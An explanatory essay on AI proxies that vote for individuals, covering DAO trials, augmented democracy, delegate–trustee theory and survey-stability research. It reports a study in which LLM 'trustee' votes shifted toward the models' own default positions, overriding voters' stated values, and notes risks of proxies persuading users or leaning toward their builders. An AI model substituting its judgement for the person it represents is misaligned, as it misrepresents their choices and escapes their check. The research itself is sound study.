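# Can an AI represent one person's worldview when it votes for them?

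## What is an AI proxy, and where is it being tried?

An AI proxy is an AI system that votes or states positions on behalf of one particular person, called the represented person. It infers that person's views from evidence about them, most often their own writing, and uses these views to answer questions the person has not considered. Nearly all current AI proxies run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they are given. The proxies that cast real votes today do so in online organisations that manage cryptocurrency funds, and their use in public elections is still only an idea.

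Suppose a housing cooperative holds forty votes a year, and one member never reads the papers that come with them. Over six years, though, she has written about two hundred posts on the members' forum. She complained when the service charge rose, opposed a plan to turn the shared garden into parking spaces, and argued more than once that the board should repair things before they break. Now the board wants to raise the charge by 8% to replace an old boiler that still works. She lets an AI system vote for her. It processes her posts, outputs "in favour" and submits her ballot.

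### From a person's writing to a ballot

The system first collects evidence about her. In *Augmented Democracy*, César Hidalgo separates active data, which people supply on purpose (such as survey answers or a correction after a wrong guess), from passive data, which they produce while doing something else, such as reading the news, shopping or using social media. Her forum posts are passive data because she wrote them to persuade her neighbours. The system then uses this evidence and the text of the boiler proposal to predict how she would vote, and casts the vote.

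Developers have two main ways of fitting an LLM to one person. The cheaper is to put text about her into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Her prompt might include a page summarising her views, a dozen of her posts, the proposal itself and an instruction to answer as she would. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so every member of the cooperative can use the same model with a different prompt. If she has written more than a prompt can usefully hold, a search program can pick out the posts closest in meaning to the proposal and insert only those, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). She can also read the prompt and correct it.

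The other way is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. A developer trains an existing model further on examples, here questions paired with people's answers, until its output moves towards those answers. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) fine-tuned six models on the choices that volunteers made in a Brazilian voting experiment. The method needs suitable examples, and the resulting weights can't be read like a prompt. In *guardian angel*, the essayist Gwern nonetheless considers prompting inadequate for a true digital twin, a model built from data about one person to predict what that person would say or do. He thinks the model must keep updating its weights as it learns from the person.

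A digital twin that predicts a cooperative member's vote and an AI proxy that casts it could run on identical software, but an error does more harm when the system casts the vote. She can correct a wrong prediction that the twin shows her, but if the proxy submits one, the cooperative counts it, and she may never find out because she delegated the vote to avoid reading the papers. The proxy also needs her authority to vote, which the law may not let her give in every kind of election.

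### The shortage of attention

People who propose AI proxies usually start from the problem of low participation. Hidalgo opened his TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, with turnout figures. Median turnout was 67% in presidential elections worldwide over the preceding thirty years and 42% in European Parliament elections. Turnout in New York's then most recent mayoral election was 24%.

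People skip elections for many reasons besides a lack of time to study policy, so better evidence for Hidalgo's diagnosis comes from schemes that ask citizens about particular decisions. Decide Madrid let residents allocate public investment, 30 million euros in the round he describes, yet only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, Senador Virtual asked the public simple questions about Senate bills for more than a decade and received a few thousand votes per bill. Participation was low even though people in both places could vote online. Hidalgo concludes that people lack the time and "cognitive bandwidth" for direct democracy, and that asking them about more decisions would reduce participation further.

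Much of the practical work on AI proxies takes place in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO is an online organisation whose members vote with digital tokens, usually in proportion to how many they hold, on how to spend a common treasury or change the software they share. Entropy Advisors' *Arbitrum DAO* (2025) put the assets of the DAO behind Arbitrum, a network that extends the Ethereum blockchain, at over $1.3 billion. Turnout can still be very low. On Arbitrum's forum, an update in *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* described a 2025 vote as successful with "more than 3%" of the votable tokens taking part.

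DAOs already let token holders lend their voting power to a human delegate who reads the proposals for them. But a few delegates can accumulate most of the influence, and some don't use it. House of Stake, the body through which token holders govern the blockchain network NEAR, found that some delegates with substantial voting power abstained or hardly voted.

The same House of Stake data suggest that the members who care most about the votes want to cast them themselves rather than use a proxy. By March 2026, 425 addresses had locked tokens to obtain voting power, and only 139 of them (32.7%) had passed that power to another address. Because these are the keenest members, the figure is little evidence of what the majority who haven't locked tokens would want.

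### Augmented democracy and its successors

Hidalgo traces his proposal to 11 January 2018, when friends and a newspaper editor in Santiago de Chile asked him for ideas about the future of democracy. He called it augmented democracy. Every participant would have a digital twin that predicts how they would vote on each bill before the national legislature. Participants would keep their data in a personal data store, choose a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and switch whenever they liked.

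Hidalgo describes the scheme as a dial. If every twin ran the same algorithm, and it copied the votes of the representative for the user's district, the result would be exactly the existing legislature. Turning the dial would let the twins depart from the representative on more and more decisions. Hidalgo did not want to try this with real laws. He proposed unofficial experiments in which the twins would predict votes but cast none that counted. Only the person concerned would see each prediction, and the public would see totals. He also thought the technology was unready, and remarked that his Alexa could not understand requests for songs in his native Spanish. LLMs have removed that obstacle, and Gudiño-Rosero, working with Hidalgo and others, has used them to rebuild the twins in experiments.

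The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made a broader case for AI proxies in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, a book excerpt published by AI Frontiers in October 2025. They argue that little information passes between citizens and government. Voters choose a candidate based on a few prominent issues, and the winner has to guess their views on the rest. An AI that had learned a voter's preferences could pass on far more. Ballots could carry hundreds of items and offer a menu of options instead of yes or no, and a popular but badly drafted proposal would not have to wait years for another attempt.

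Schneier and Sanders want the AI to begin as an adviser. It would help the voter decide, asking for her position only when her past behaviour did not make it clear. They call authorising it to vote for her "far more speculative". As a further step, they imagine a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote, while voters step in on the issues they care about most. They admit to "an awful lot of 'ifs' and 'coulds'". The proxy must not misread the voter, misdescribe the ballot question, lean towards the views of the company that built it, or be vulnerable to hacking.

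Their deepest worry would remain even if engineers met all those conditions. They argue that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having them for an AI to discover. A citizen who leaves the arguing to a proxy may therefore stop forming preferences. This is a serious objection to the more ambitious versions of their own idea, and they end by asking for tools that keep citizens engaged.

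Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, brought the idea back to DAOs in a post on X on 21 February 2026, a month after he had criticised them for drifting into low participation and concentrated power. According to a press report that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished, he wanted members to stop handing their votes to large token holders and to use personal AI models that draw on their past messages and stated values. He objected that under ordinary delegation, members lose all influence once they delegate. A personal agent would infer a member's preferences from their writing and cast all the necessary votes.

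The agent was one of four parts of Buterin's design. A second report on MEXC lists the others as agents for public conversation, markets for suggestions, and multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography that lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their data to one another. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes him as calling the prospect that "AI becomes the government" dystopian. His post set out a design, and a working voting agent had yet to be built.

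### Plans and working systems in 2026

By then the NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR network, had published a timetable. In the 2025 *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap*, Jack Laing of the foundation divided the work into three phases, in which AI would first support human decisions, then represent people as "AI Proxies", and later organise them. For the second phase he planned digital twins. A member would choose a ready-made persona close to their own views and personalise it with a private memory and their own documents. Members who wanted a closer likeness could then fine-tune a model. He forecast the twins for the first quarter of 2026.

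Readers found the draft overwhelming, and the final version postponed personalisation. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* promised a single delegate agent for the same quarter that would vote based on general evaluations of each proposal, such as its fit with NEAR's mission. Members would be able to copy and personalise the agent only after a later upgrade. The initial delegate would not have been an AI proxy, because it would have voted the same way regardless of whom it represented. The same is true of the "AI President" that NEAR's Lane Rettig, in his conference talk *H-AI-L to the Chief* (2025), said his team was building.

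The team announced one release in the discussion under the roadmap, an early test version of a dashboard that screens proposals. House of Stake's plan for April to December 2026 concentrates on economic policy and does not mention AI delegates. This omission is only weak evidence that the foundation has dropped them, because its product team works to a separate roadmap. Still, NEAR's digital twins are only a plan so far. Laing expected AI delegates to take years to gain a majority of the voting power, "if ever".

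Event Horizon, a project that votes in DAOs on behalf of small token holders, has gone furthest. It began without AI. L2BEAT, a research group that also serves as a delegate, recounts that in September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO lent the project the voting power of 7 million ARB, Arbitrum's token, for one year. Anyone could join and help decide how to use these votes. Joining was free and, by Event Horizon's account, took a few seconds. L2BEAT had voted for the loan hoping it would bring many community members into governance, but did not see that happen. Event Horizon concluded that people wanted a voice without the work of governance, so it gave each user an AI agent, calling the user an emperor and the agent a consul.

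One Arbitrum delegate explained the weak response differently, arguing in the forum thread *Event Horizon Updates* that the random user "simply isn't interested", even with 7 million votes to influence. It matters which explanation is right, because a proxy can represent a busy person's opinions, but an uninterested person may have no opinion on the matter, and the proxy would then have to base its vote on something else.

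According to Event Horizon's *Technical specifications*, when a DAO publishes a proposal, Event Horizon copies it to its own voting space and runs every registered agent. Each agent receives a description of the user's personality, a list of things the user has asked it to remember, the full proposal and supporting material such as forum discussions. The LLM votes for or against, or abstains, and gives its reasons, and the system signs the ballot with the key to the agent's digital wallet. The agent votes by default, even while the user is offline, but the user can override it by voting manually. All agents share the same weights and library of documents, so only the text about the user at the top of the prompt tailors an agent to that person.

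That may be too little. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative* lists the lack of differentiation among agents as one of the greatest limits of the approach. It says that prompts alone make "subtle differences" and that anything more meaningful takes fine-tuning. Event Horizon reported that 160 of 161 ballots favoured a software upgrade for another network, Scroll. The upgrade may have been uncontroversial, and the users would have agreed on it too, or one model may have given nearly the same answer 160 times. We could tell which only by comparing the ballots with what the users themselves thought.

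Pooling adds another distortion, because Event Horizon counts the agents' ballots and then casts the pool's entire voting power for the winning side. Even if a user's agent correctly votes no, the pool votes yes in the DAO when most of the other agents vote yes.

In May 2025 L2BEAT asked the Arbitrum DAO to reconsider the loan, arguing that members had approved a scheme for human voters, not AI agents. The DAO cut the loan from 7 million ARB to 100,000, and the rest went back to the treasury. L2BEAT had chosen that figure so that the experiment could continue without decisively swinging any vote. Event Horizon's own pool backed the cut by 189 votes to 25, according to a tally in *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, but outsiders could not tell how many of those votes came from agents rather than people.

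The system has kept running. At the end of 2025 the pool voted on an Arbitrum council election, which hvax.eth posted as *[ARBITRUM] AGV*. Every registered agent votes automatically, so the pool's ballot count no longer shows how many people are paying attention. In mid-2026 Goverland (2026), a site that tracks DAO votes, still listed new Arbitrum proposals in Event Horizon's voting space, and the project's documentation named six other DAOs in which its agents vote, including Optimism and Uniswap.

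## Should it vote as you would, or as would serve you best?

The cooperative member's proxy voted to raise the service charge and replace the boiler. Whether that vote was faithful depends on what a proxy should aim to do, and there are at least four possible aims.

Suppose money is tight for her this month. If she opened the papers herself on the evening of the vote, she would see the 8% increase, stop reading and vote against. Later in the papers, an engineer estimates an even chance that the boiler will fail within two winters and warns that an emergency replacement would cost 50% more. She has argued for years that the board should repair things before they break, so after an hour with the engineer's figures she would vote in favour, even though she is moving out next summer and will get little use from a new boiler. Financially, she would be better off if the plan failed. Had she gone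 to the meeting, she would have asked the board to spread the increase over two years, and enough neighbours would have backed her for the board to change the motion before the vote.

A proxy could therefore cast the vote she would cast today, which is against, or the vote she would cast if she were informed and had thought about it, which is in favour. It could also cast the vote that serves her interests, which is against, but for a reason she would not have thought of that evening. Or it could try to produce the collective outcome there would have been with her present, but a vote alone cannot do that here, because her contribution would have been a speech. Today's vote and the vote in her interest are the same only by coincidence. If her move fell through, the boiler would be worth having, but she would still vote against it because she would stop reading at the 8%.

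Developers can check an AI's prediction of how a person would vote today by asking her to vote. To check a prediction of how she would vote after an hour's reading, they would have to persuade her to do the reading first. It is even harder to check whether a vote serves her interests, because there is no agreed way to measure them.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about the same choice for human representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* defines delegates as representatives who follow the expressed preferences of the people they represent, and trustees as those who follow their own understanding of the best action. An AI proxy usually faces questions on which the person has expressed no preference, so the delegate standard has to mean voting as she would. Under the trustee standard, the proxy votes for what it judges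 will serve her best.

The best-known defence of trustees is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave on 3 November 1774, just after winning a seat in Parliament. A colleague had told the voters that members should obey their instructions. Burke replied that a representative should give great weight to voters' wishes but also owes them his judgement, and that he "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

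He argued that making laws is a matter of reason, and that binding instructions settle a question before it is discussed, leaving the decision to people who may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. He also argued that Parliament is the assembly of one nation with one interest, so a member has to put the general good above the local wishes of Bristol.

The complaint about instructions has some force against a proxy that follows a fixed list of them, but much less against one that reads the proposal and the debate before predicting how its user would respond, as Event Horizon's agents do. Burke's appeal to the general good fits AI proxies badly, because a cooperative counts votes to find out what its members want. If every proxy instead voted for its own estimate of the common good, and most of them ran on the same LLM, the count would mainly measure that LLM's output.

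Burke's voters could also vote him out. According to an editor's note to the speech, he went against their wishes on several issues and caused so much discontent that he could not have won in 1780. He withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from a patron. The editor thinks he may well have been right on the issues, but Bristol could still choose somebody else. A member who never looks at her proxy's votes has given up that check.

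The political theorist Hanna Pitkin examines both standards in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She reads Burke as holding that an interest has "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality". On this view, Bristol's voters can be wrong about the city's interest while their member of Parliament is right. Without something like that assumption, it is hard to see what a trustee would be judging.

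Pitkin does not think representing someone means imitating them either. She imagines taking the place of a man called Jones at a financial conference because he is bad with numbers. Jones would give up and probably make the wrong decision, and surely she doesn't owe it to him to do the same. She can try to do what he would want or what is best for him, but copying his behaviour would defeat the purpose of sending her.

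This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the delegate standard. The cooperative member handed over her vote because she doesn't read the papers. If the proxy perfectly predicted how she would vote tonight, it would vote as if it hadn't read them either. A ballot would be cast in her name, but she would gain nothing from the proxy having read every page.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin keeps both standards and accepts the tension between them. Representatives may act on their own understanding of their constituents' interests, but they must give reasons when they go against their constituents' preferences, and constituents may judge them by those preferences. Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify an objective interest, but the demand for reasons is still useful for an AI proxy, which could by default vote as it predicts the member would and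 explain any departure. However, an LLM can write a plausible explanation for almost any vote, so the explanations protect the member only if she reads some of them.

### The vote she would cast if she knew more

Jones would presumably want someone who understands the figures to manage his money. This suggests that an AI voting for a person should keep their values but correct their information and reasoning, a middle course between copying them and overruling them.

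Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, developed a far more ambitious version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred chose A only because he guessed wrong about where the diamond was. Someone who knew this and handed him box A would be giving him what he asked for without helping him.

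Yudkowsky proposed that a machine powerful enough to reshape the world should act on the volition of humankind, where people's extrapolated wishes agree. He described this as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. A proxy that votes on a boiler needs only the first two conditions. It can estimate how the member would vote if she knew what the engineer knows and had time to think.

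Three of his measures help to show when even this modest extrapolation is safe:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. If the member could plausibly come down on either side after reading the survey, the spread is large.
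- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If she would complain about the charge should the board buy a boiler, and about the cold should it not, then her volition on the matter is muddled.

Ideal-adviser theories in ethics make the related claim that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised objections to these theories that also apply here. Sobel doubted that there is a single fully informed version of anyone. To compare two ways of life properly, a person would have to know what it is like to live each one, and living one changes how the other feels. A person who learned the same things in a different order might therefore give different advice. Rosati worried that the informed version may have changed so much that the actual person has no reason to accept that version's authority. Yudkowsky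 acknowledges this difficulty when he asks whether today's Fred would recognise the future Freds who had learned so much and given up so many of his beliefs.

The best reply is to drop the requirement that the adviser be fully informed. Yudkowsky himself advises people, when helping a friend, not to extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A proxy that follows this rule may take account of the engineer's survey, because the member would accept it as relevant as soon as she saw it, but it may not vote as she would after a degree in economics. The adviser is then still recognisably her, having read one more document, and not the stranger Rosati describes.

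Sobel's problem returns on a smaller scale, because someone has to choose which document informs the vote. The engineer's survey might lead the member to vote in favour, while a letter from a neighbour who can't afford the increase might lead her to vote against. She would accept either as relevant, and the order in which she read them could matter. When extrapolation is this uncertain, Yudkowsky wants his machine to leave the problem pending and call a programmer rather than guess. A voting proxy could ask the member instead. The informed vote also assumes that her view is settled enough to extrapolate from, which is an empirical question.

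### Leaving the outcome as it would have been

The member would also have spoken at the meeting, and none of this covers that speech. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) offers a standard that covers it. The paper defines a good representative by what happens to the group's decision when the representative replaces the person.

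Their definition treats a collective decision as a process with several stages. Each participant has a behaviour, written π, which gives the probability of everything she might say or do at each stage. A mechanism, written τ, turns what everyone says or does into the next stage and eventually into an outcome, ω. The mechanism could be a vote count or a mediator who drafts compromises. Let π\* stand for the behaviour of the real group and π̃ for the behaviour of the same group with one or more members replaced by AI representatives. There are then three ways in which π̃ might count as equivalent to π\*:

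1. The representatives say and do the same things with the same probabilities in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues call such representatives digital clones.
2. At every stage, the replacement makes no difference to the expected value of what comes next, however we choose to value it.
3. The replacement makes no difference to the expected payoffs at the end of the process.

A group that meets one condition also meets those below it, so the last is the easiest to satisfy. Jarrett and colleagues prefer it because they find cloning both too strict and too weak as a test. It is too strict because a representative need not copy spelling mistakes or turns of phrase that have no effect on the decision. It is too weak because a slight mismatch in one round can grow as the mechanism feeds it into later rounds. They therefore score a representative by the gap between the two groups' results:

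gap = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

Here Q assigns each participant a payoff for an outcome, E is the expected value, and L measures how far apart the two sets of payoffs are. The maximum is the worst case across all the mechanisms and payoff functions considered. A gap of zero means perfect representation.

On a single ballot, the formula can give a gap of zero even when the proxy votes differently from the member. Suppose the boiler plan passes by 61 votes to 20, and the proxy votes in favour when the member would have voted against. The plan passes either way, so the gap is zero. Taking the maximum over several mechanisms can prevent this, but only if they include closer contests. If they include one in which her vote alone decides, the gap is zero only when the proxy votes as she would. For a plain yes-or-no vote, the criterion either doesn't count mistakes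 that leave the outcome unchanged or amounts to the delegate standard. It adds more when people negotiate, draft and amend.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea in that kind of setting, using data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed divisive political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, and an LLM acting as mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on. Each person then criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion weights, to write the criticisms. They tested these models on 462 people and on questions that were not in the training data.

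Replacing one person's criticism, or the whole group's, with text from the fine-tuned models lowered the estimated payoffs little or not at all. Models without this training did significantly worse. The larger fine-tuned model could also reproduce an individual's particular concern. One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that rich people would leave the country, and the larger model's criticism included that worry. The smaller model wrote only a bland statement of agreement.

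This is a much easier task than voting on a question the person has never considered, because the models wrote only the criticism and already had the opinion that the same person had just written on the same question. A separate model, not the participants, estimated how far each person would agree with the revised statement, and the researchers say that future work should ask people. When the researchers replaced only one criticism, a second model used as a judge rated the resulting statements about equally close to the originals, whichever representative had written it. They attribute this to the mediator, which tended to disregard outlying criticisms. Judging by outcomes can therefore make an unfaithful representative look faithful when the person's own criticism would have been disregarded anyway.

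A proxy may learn more from a person's past writing than from their demographics. Giving the model a participant's opinions and criticisms on other questions improved its predictions of their exact words far more than giving it their age, income, party and other demographic details. Adding those details to the writing made almost no further difference. However, the writing may have helped partly by revealing style, which has no effect on a ballot.

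Jarrett and colleagues built their representatives to simulate group decisions so that designers could improve the rules before using them. They do not advocate replacing the people accountable for decisions with the models.

### Would she recognise the vote as her own?

Because payoffs are hard to measure, another approach is to let the represented person judge the agent. The Collective Intelligence Project's *There will soon be millions of AI agents working on our behalf* proposes doing this with a Volitional Turing Test. Alan Turing's original test asked whether a judge could tell a machine's conversation from a human's. An agent passes the new test if you can't tell its decisions from those you would have made yourself.

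The proposal doesn't specify which decisions these are. The project calls its agent a "delegate" that keeps other AI systems acting in the person's "best interest", and so combines the two standards that Burke set against each other. Which standard applied would depend on how someone ran the test. If the member voted first and then compared her ballot with the proxy's, she would be checking whether it voted as she would today. If she saw the proxy's vote and reasons first, she might find the engineer's figures convincing and say that she would have voted the same way. The proxy could then pass by correctly extrapolating slightly from her views, or by talking her into a view she didn't hold. Recording her votes before she saw the proxy's reasons would at least show how often it had changed her mind.

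The project's published evaluation, *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, does not include this test. It describes giving an LLM a group's demographic profile and some of its real survey answers, then having the model predict what percentage of the group would choose each answer to a new question. In one example, the group is urban American women aged 18 to 25, 70% of whom found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and the new question is about emotional bonds with AI chatbots. The evaluators compare the model's prediction with the answers people gave in Global Dialogues, the project's international surveys.

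A good score would be useful for simulating public opinion, but it is weak evidence that a model can represent one woman in the group. Suppose 60% of the group favour a proposal and 40% oppose it. A model that predicts these percentages exactly gets a perfect score, even if it can't tell who is on which side. If it then had to vote for each woman with no further information, its best strategy would be to vote in favour every time, which would misrepresent 40% of them. A proxy's accuracy can show that it represents her in particular only if it beats a baseline like this, which uses no information about the individual. The project says that the Volitional Turing Test informs the framework's design, but an evaluation of personal proxies would have to score predictions person by person.

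### What happens when the model judges a voter's interests

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the delegate and trustee standards. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then each voted on each voter's behalf. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

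The results cover ten contested policies, such as a higher minimum wage, more immigration and universal healthcare. They also cover five policies on which experts largely agree, concerning carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination for schoolchildren. The researchers worded every policy both ways, so that a "yes" to one version meant a "no" to the other. To find each model's default position, they gave it no voter profile and asked whether each policy would benefit society as a whole.

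For the delegate votes, they asked the model how the person in the biography would vote. For the trustee votes, they asked it to score how good or bad each result would be for that person, from 0 to 100, and worked out the vote with one of two formulas. The first uses a score u for each of six five-year periods, numbered t = 0 to 5:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

If α is 1, the last five years count as much as the first. If it is 0.5, they count for only about 3% as much. The second formula uses one short-term and one long-term score:

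U(α) = α × u(short) + (1 − α) × u(long)

In both cases, the trustee votes yes if the total for "yes" is higher than the total for "no". A value of α near 1 favours the long term in the first formula but the short term in the second.

In one of the published examples, the trustee's vote depends on α. Maria is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. Claude's scores for universal healthcare were 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term if she voted yes, and 75 and 50 if she voted no. With the second formula, "yes" comes to 70 − 15α and "no" to 50 + 25α, so the two are equal when α is 0.5. The trustee votes yes below that value and no above it, so whoever sets α decides Maria's vote. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote no.

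The trustee and the delegate can also vote differently for reasons unrelated to time. As delegate, GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supports her family, would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As trustee, it scored her welfare at 85 and 90 with a "yes" vote and at 50 and 40 with a "no" vote, so "yes" wins at every value of α. The vote changed because the researchers asked what would benefit Margaret, and her belief in self-reliance hardly counted toward that.

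On the contested policies, weighting the long term heavily moved the votes towards the model default in all four models:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model default | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from an average of 59% among the delegate votes to 92% among the trustee votes.

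The change was very uneven across voters. Agreement with the model default rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republican profiles and from 78% to 81% for independents, but fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. The gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 percentage points to about 24, and much of what distinguished one voter from another disappeared. Agreement also rose more for profiles with incomes under $50,000 (from 54% to 76%) than for those with incomes over $100,000 (from 73% to 78%).

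Fulay and colleagues interpret the movement as bias from the model's own positions. Bias probably explains a large part of it, but a universal pension would pay a poor voter money, so some of the movement among low-income profiles could reflect a fair estimate of their interests. The immigration result is harder to explain this way, because it isn't obvious why more immigration would benefit nearly every one of 100 very different people.

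The case for trustees rests on the five policies with an expert consensus. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% in delegate votes to nearly 100% in trustee votes, and Republican profiles' agreement with experts across the five policies rose from 68% to 87%. But the models' defaults almost always matched the expert view on these policies too, so a trustee that merely repeated its default would have moved in the same direction as one that reasoned well from the evidence. The improvement also didn't hold for every model. GPT-4o mini's trustee votes agreed with experts slightly less on average than its delegate votes, and on raising tariffs its agreement fell from 64% to 3%.

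No real voters took part, so nobody could check whether the delegate votes were accurate or whether the trustee votes would have served anyone. Since GPT-4o invented the voters, their delegate votes may also follow party lines more closely than real people's do. A real woman in Margaret's position might well want the pension, in which case both standards would produce the same vote. Fulay and colleagues want future studies to test whether people endorse a trustee's reasoning once they understand the trade-offs. Until then, they argue, a system that uses its own judgement about people's interests should tell those people that it does.

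## Do people have stable political views for an AI to find?

Checking a proxy is hard even against real voters, because many people give different answers when an interviewer asks them the same question twice. If the cooperative member supports the boiler plan in March and opposes it in April, a proxy that votes for the plan matches only her March answer. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about why people's answers change, and what a proxy should try to predict depends on which explanation is right.

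### How often answers change

The American National Election Studies, a long-running series of academic surveys, interviewed the same people in January and June 1980. One question was about how hard the United States should try to get along with Russia, and another about cutting government services to save money. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, sorted the replies into two opposing sides, a middle position and "unsure". Only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

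These figures overstate how many people would switch sides on a yes-or-no ballot, because many had only moved into or out of the middle or "unsure" categories. Among those who took a side in both interviews, the published percentages imply that about 24% switched sides on Russia and about 20% on services.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found a similar rate when they repeated a question within a single survey, which left almost no time for opinions to change. Most of their questions offered a choice between two hypothetical candidates, each with a list of attributes, and the same choice appeared again a few questions later. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people reversed their choice, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had chosen at random. In an earlier study that used this method with 9,472 people, nobody mentioned seeing a question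 twice.

Some people also change their answers about real votes, though people may waver less over matters they have argued about for years than over invented candidates. In 1948, researchers in Elmira, New York, asked people about their actual vote choice twice, a month apart, and Jenke and King estimate that between 11% and 33% changed their answer. The estimate is a range because some people dropped out before the second interview.

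### Missing opinions or vague questions

The dispute began with *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964). Philip Converse found only weak correlations between the answers that the same Americans gave in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He concluded that large parts of the electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that politicians had fought over for years. On his account, such people choose an option almost at random out of politeness to the interviewer, and he called their answers non-attitudes. A proxy could not represent the member's view of the boiler if she had none.

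In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Christopher Achen (1975) attributed inconsistent survey answers to vague questions. Someone with a firm opinion may still be unsure what "fewer services" covers, or whether her view belongs at point 3 or point 5 on a scale. Achen estimated how much error this vagueness would cause, applied the estimate to the main earlier study, and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency there.

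In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) tried to remove the error by averaging each person's answers to several questions on the same subject. If each answer combines a stable view with a random mistake, averaging should cancel out most of the mistakes. The averages were much more stable than single answers. Politically knowledgeable people were also only modestly more stable than the rest, as we would expect if the instability came from the questions.

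Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, point out that averaging a person's answers cancels random variation of any kind, including variation in the opinions themselves. The greater stability of an average therefore can't show that the questions were to blame. In an American panel that ran from 1972 to 1976, the correlation between a person's earlier and later positions averaged 0.43 for single economic questions and 0.61 for a scale combining four of them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Either vague wording or wavering opinions could explain that increase.

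Averaging a person's answers also helps a proxy less than it helps a political scientist. Her average over many economic questions may reliably show that she leans towards public spending. But the proxy has to vote on individual proposals, and her view of any one of them may still be hard to predict.

### People who see both sides

Zaller and Feldman rejected both camps' assumption that a person normally has a single attitude on each issue. In their account, people have many "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side or the other, and most people have them on both sides of most issues. When asked a question, people average whichever considerations come to mind, which depends partly on chance and partly on what they have thought about recently.

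In May, one teacher in their study strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher may have held both opinions throughout and thought of a different one each time.

To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. The questions covered job guarantees, aid to black Americans, and government services. Half of the respondents answered each question and then told the interviewer what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the main ideas in each question before answering it. Coders noted which side each remark favoured.

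Depending on the issue, 36% to 48% of people who explained themselves afterwards showed some sign of being divided, compared with about 75% of those who stopped to think first. People whose remarks all pointed the same way were also more likely to repeat their answer. Among those who explained themselves afterwards, 91% of people with fully consistent remarks gave the same answer on job guarantees in both months, compared with 50% of people whose remarks were evenly balanced. The balanced group had only seven people, but the same pattern appeared on the other issues.

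These results held only when the researchers combined remarks from both interviews. The consistency of a person's remarks in one interview hardly predicted whether she would change her answer in the next. The teacher, for instance, sounded certain in both interviews. So a developer can't tell which of the member's views are stable just by asking her once how sure she is.

The evidence has weaknesses. Coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of the remarks. People who explained an answer after giving it may have been justifying it rather than reporting how they reached it. Zaller and Feldman accept that the correlation between remarks and answers doesn't prove that the remarks caused the answers.

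### Whose views are stable?

If vague questions caused most of the instability, everyone should find them about equally vague. Freeder and colleagues looked for a group that differed, using American and British surveys that followed the same people over more than one interview. They sorted people by whether they could correctly place the parties or candidates relative to each other on each issue. Converse called this knowledge of "what goes with what". An example is knowing which of two parties wants higher taxes on the rich.

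This knowledge made a large difference. On scales that averaged answers to four economic questions, the average correlation between people's earlier and later positions was 0.34 for those who placed the parties wrongly on all four questions and 0.82 for those who placed them correctly on all four. Averaging had already removed much of the error that vague wording could cause, so most of the remaining gap probably reflects how stable the opinions themselves were.

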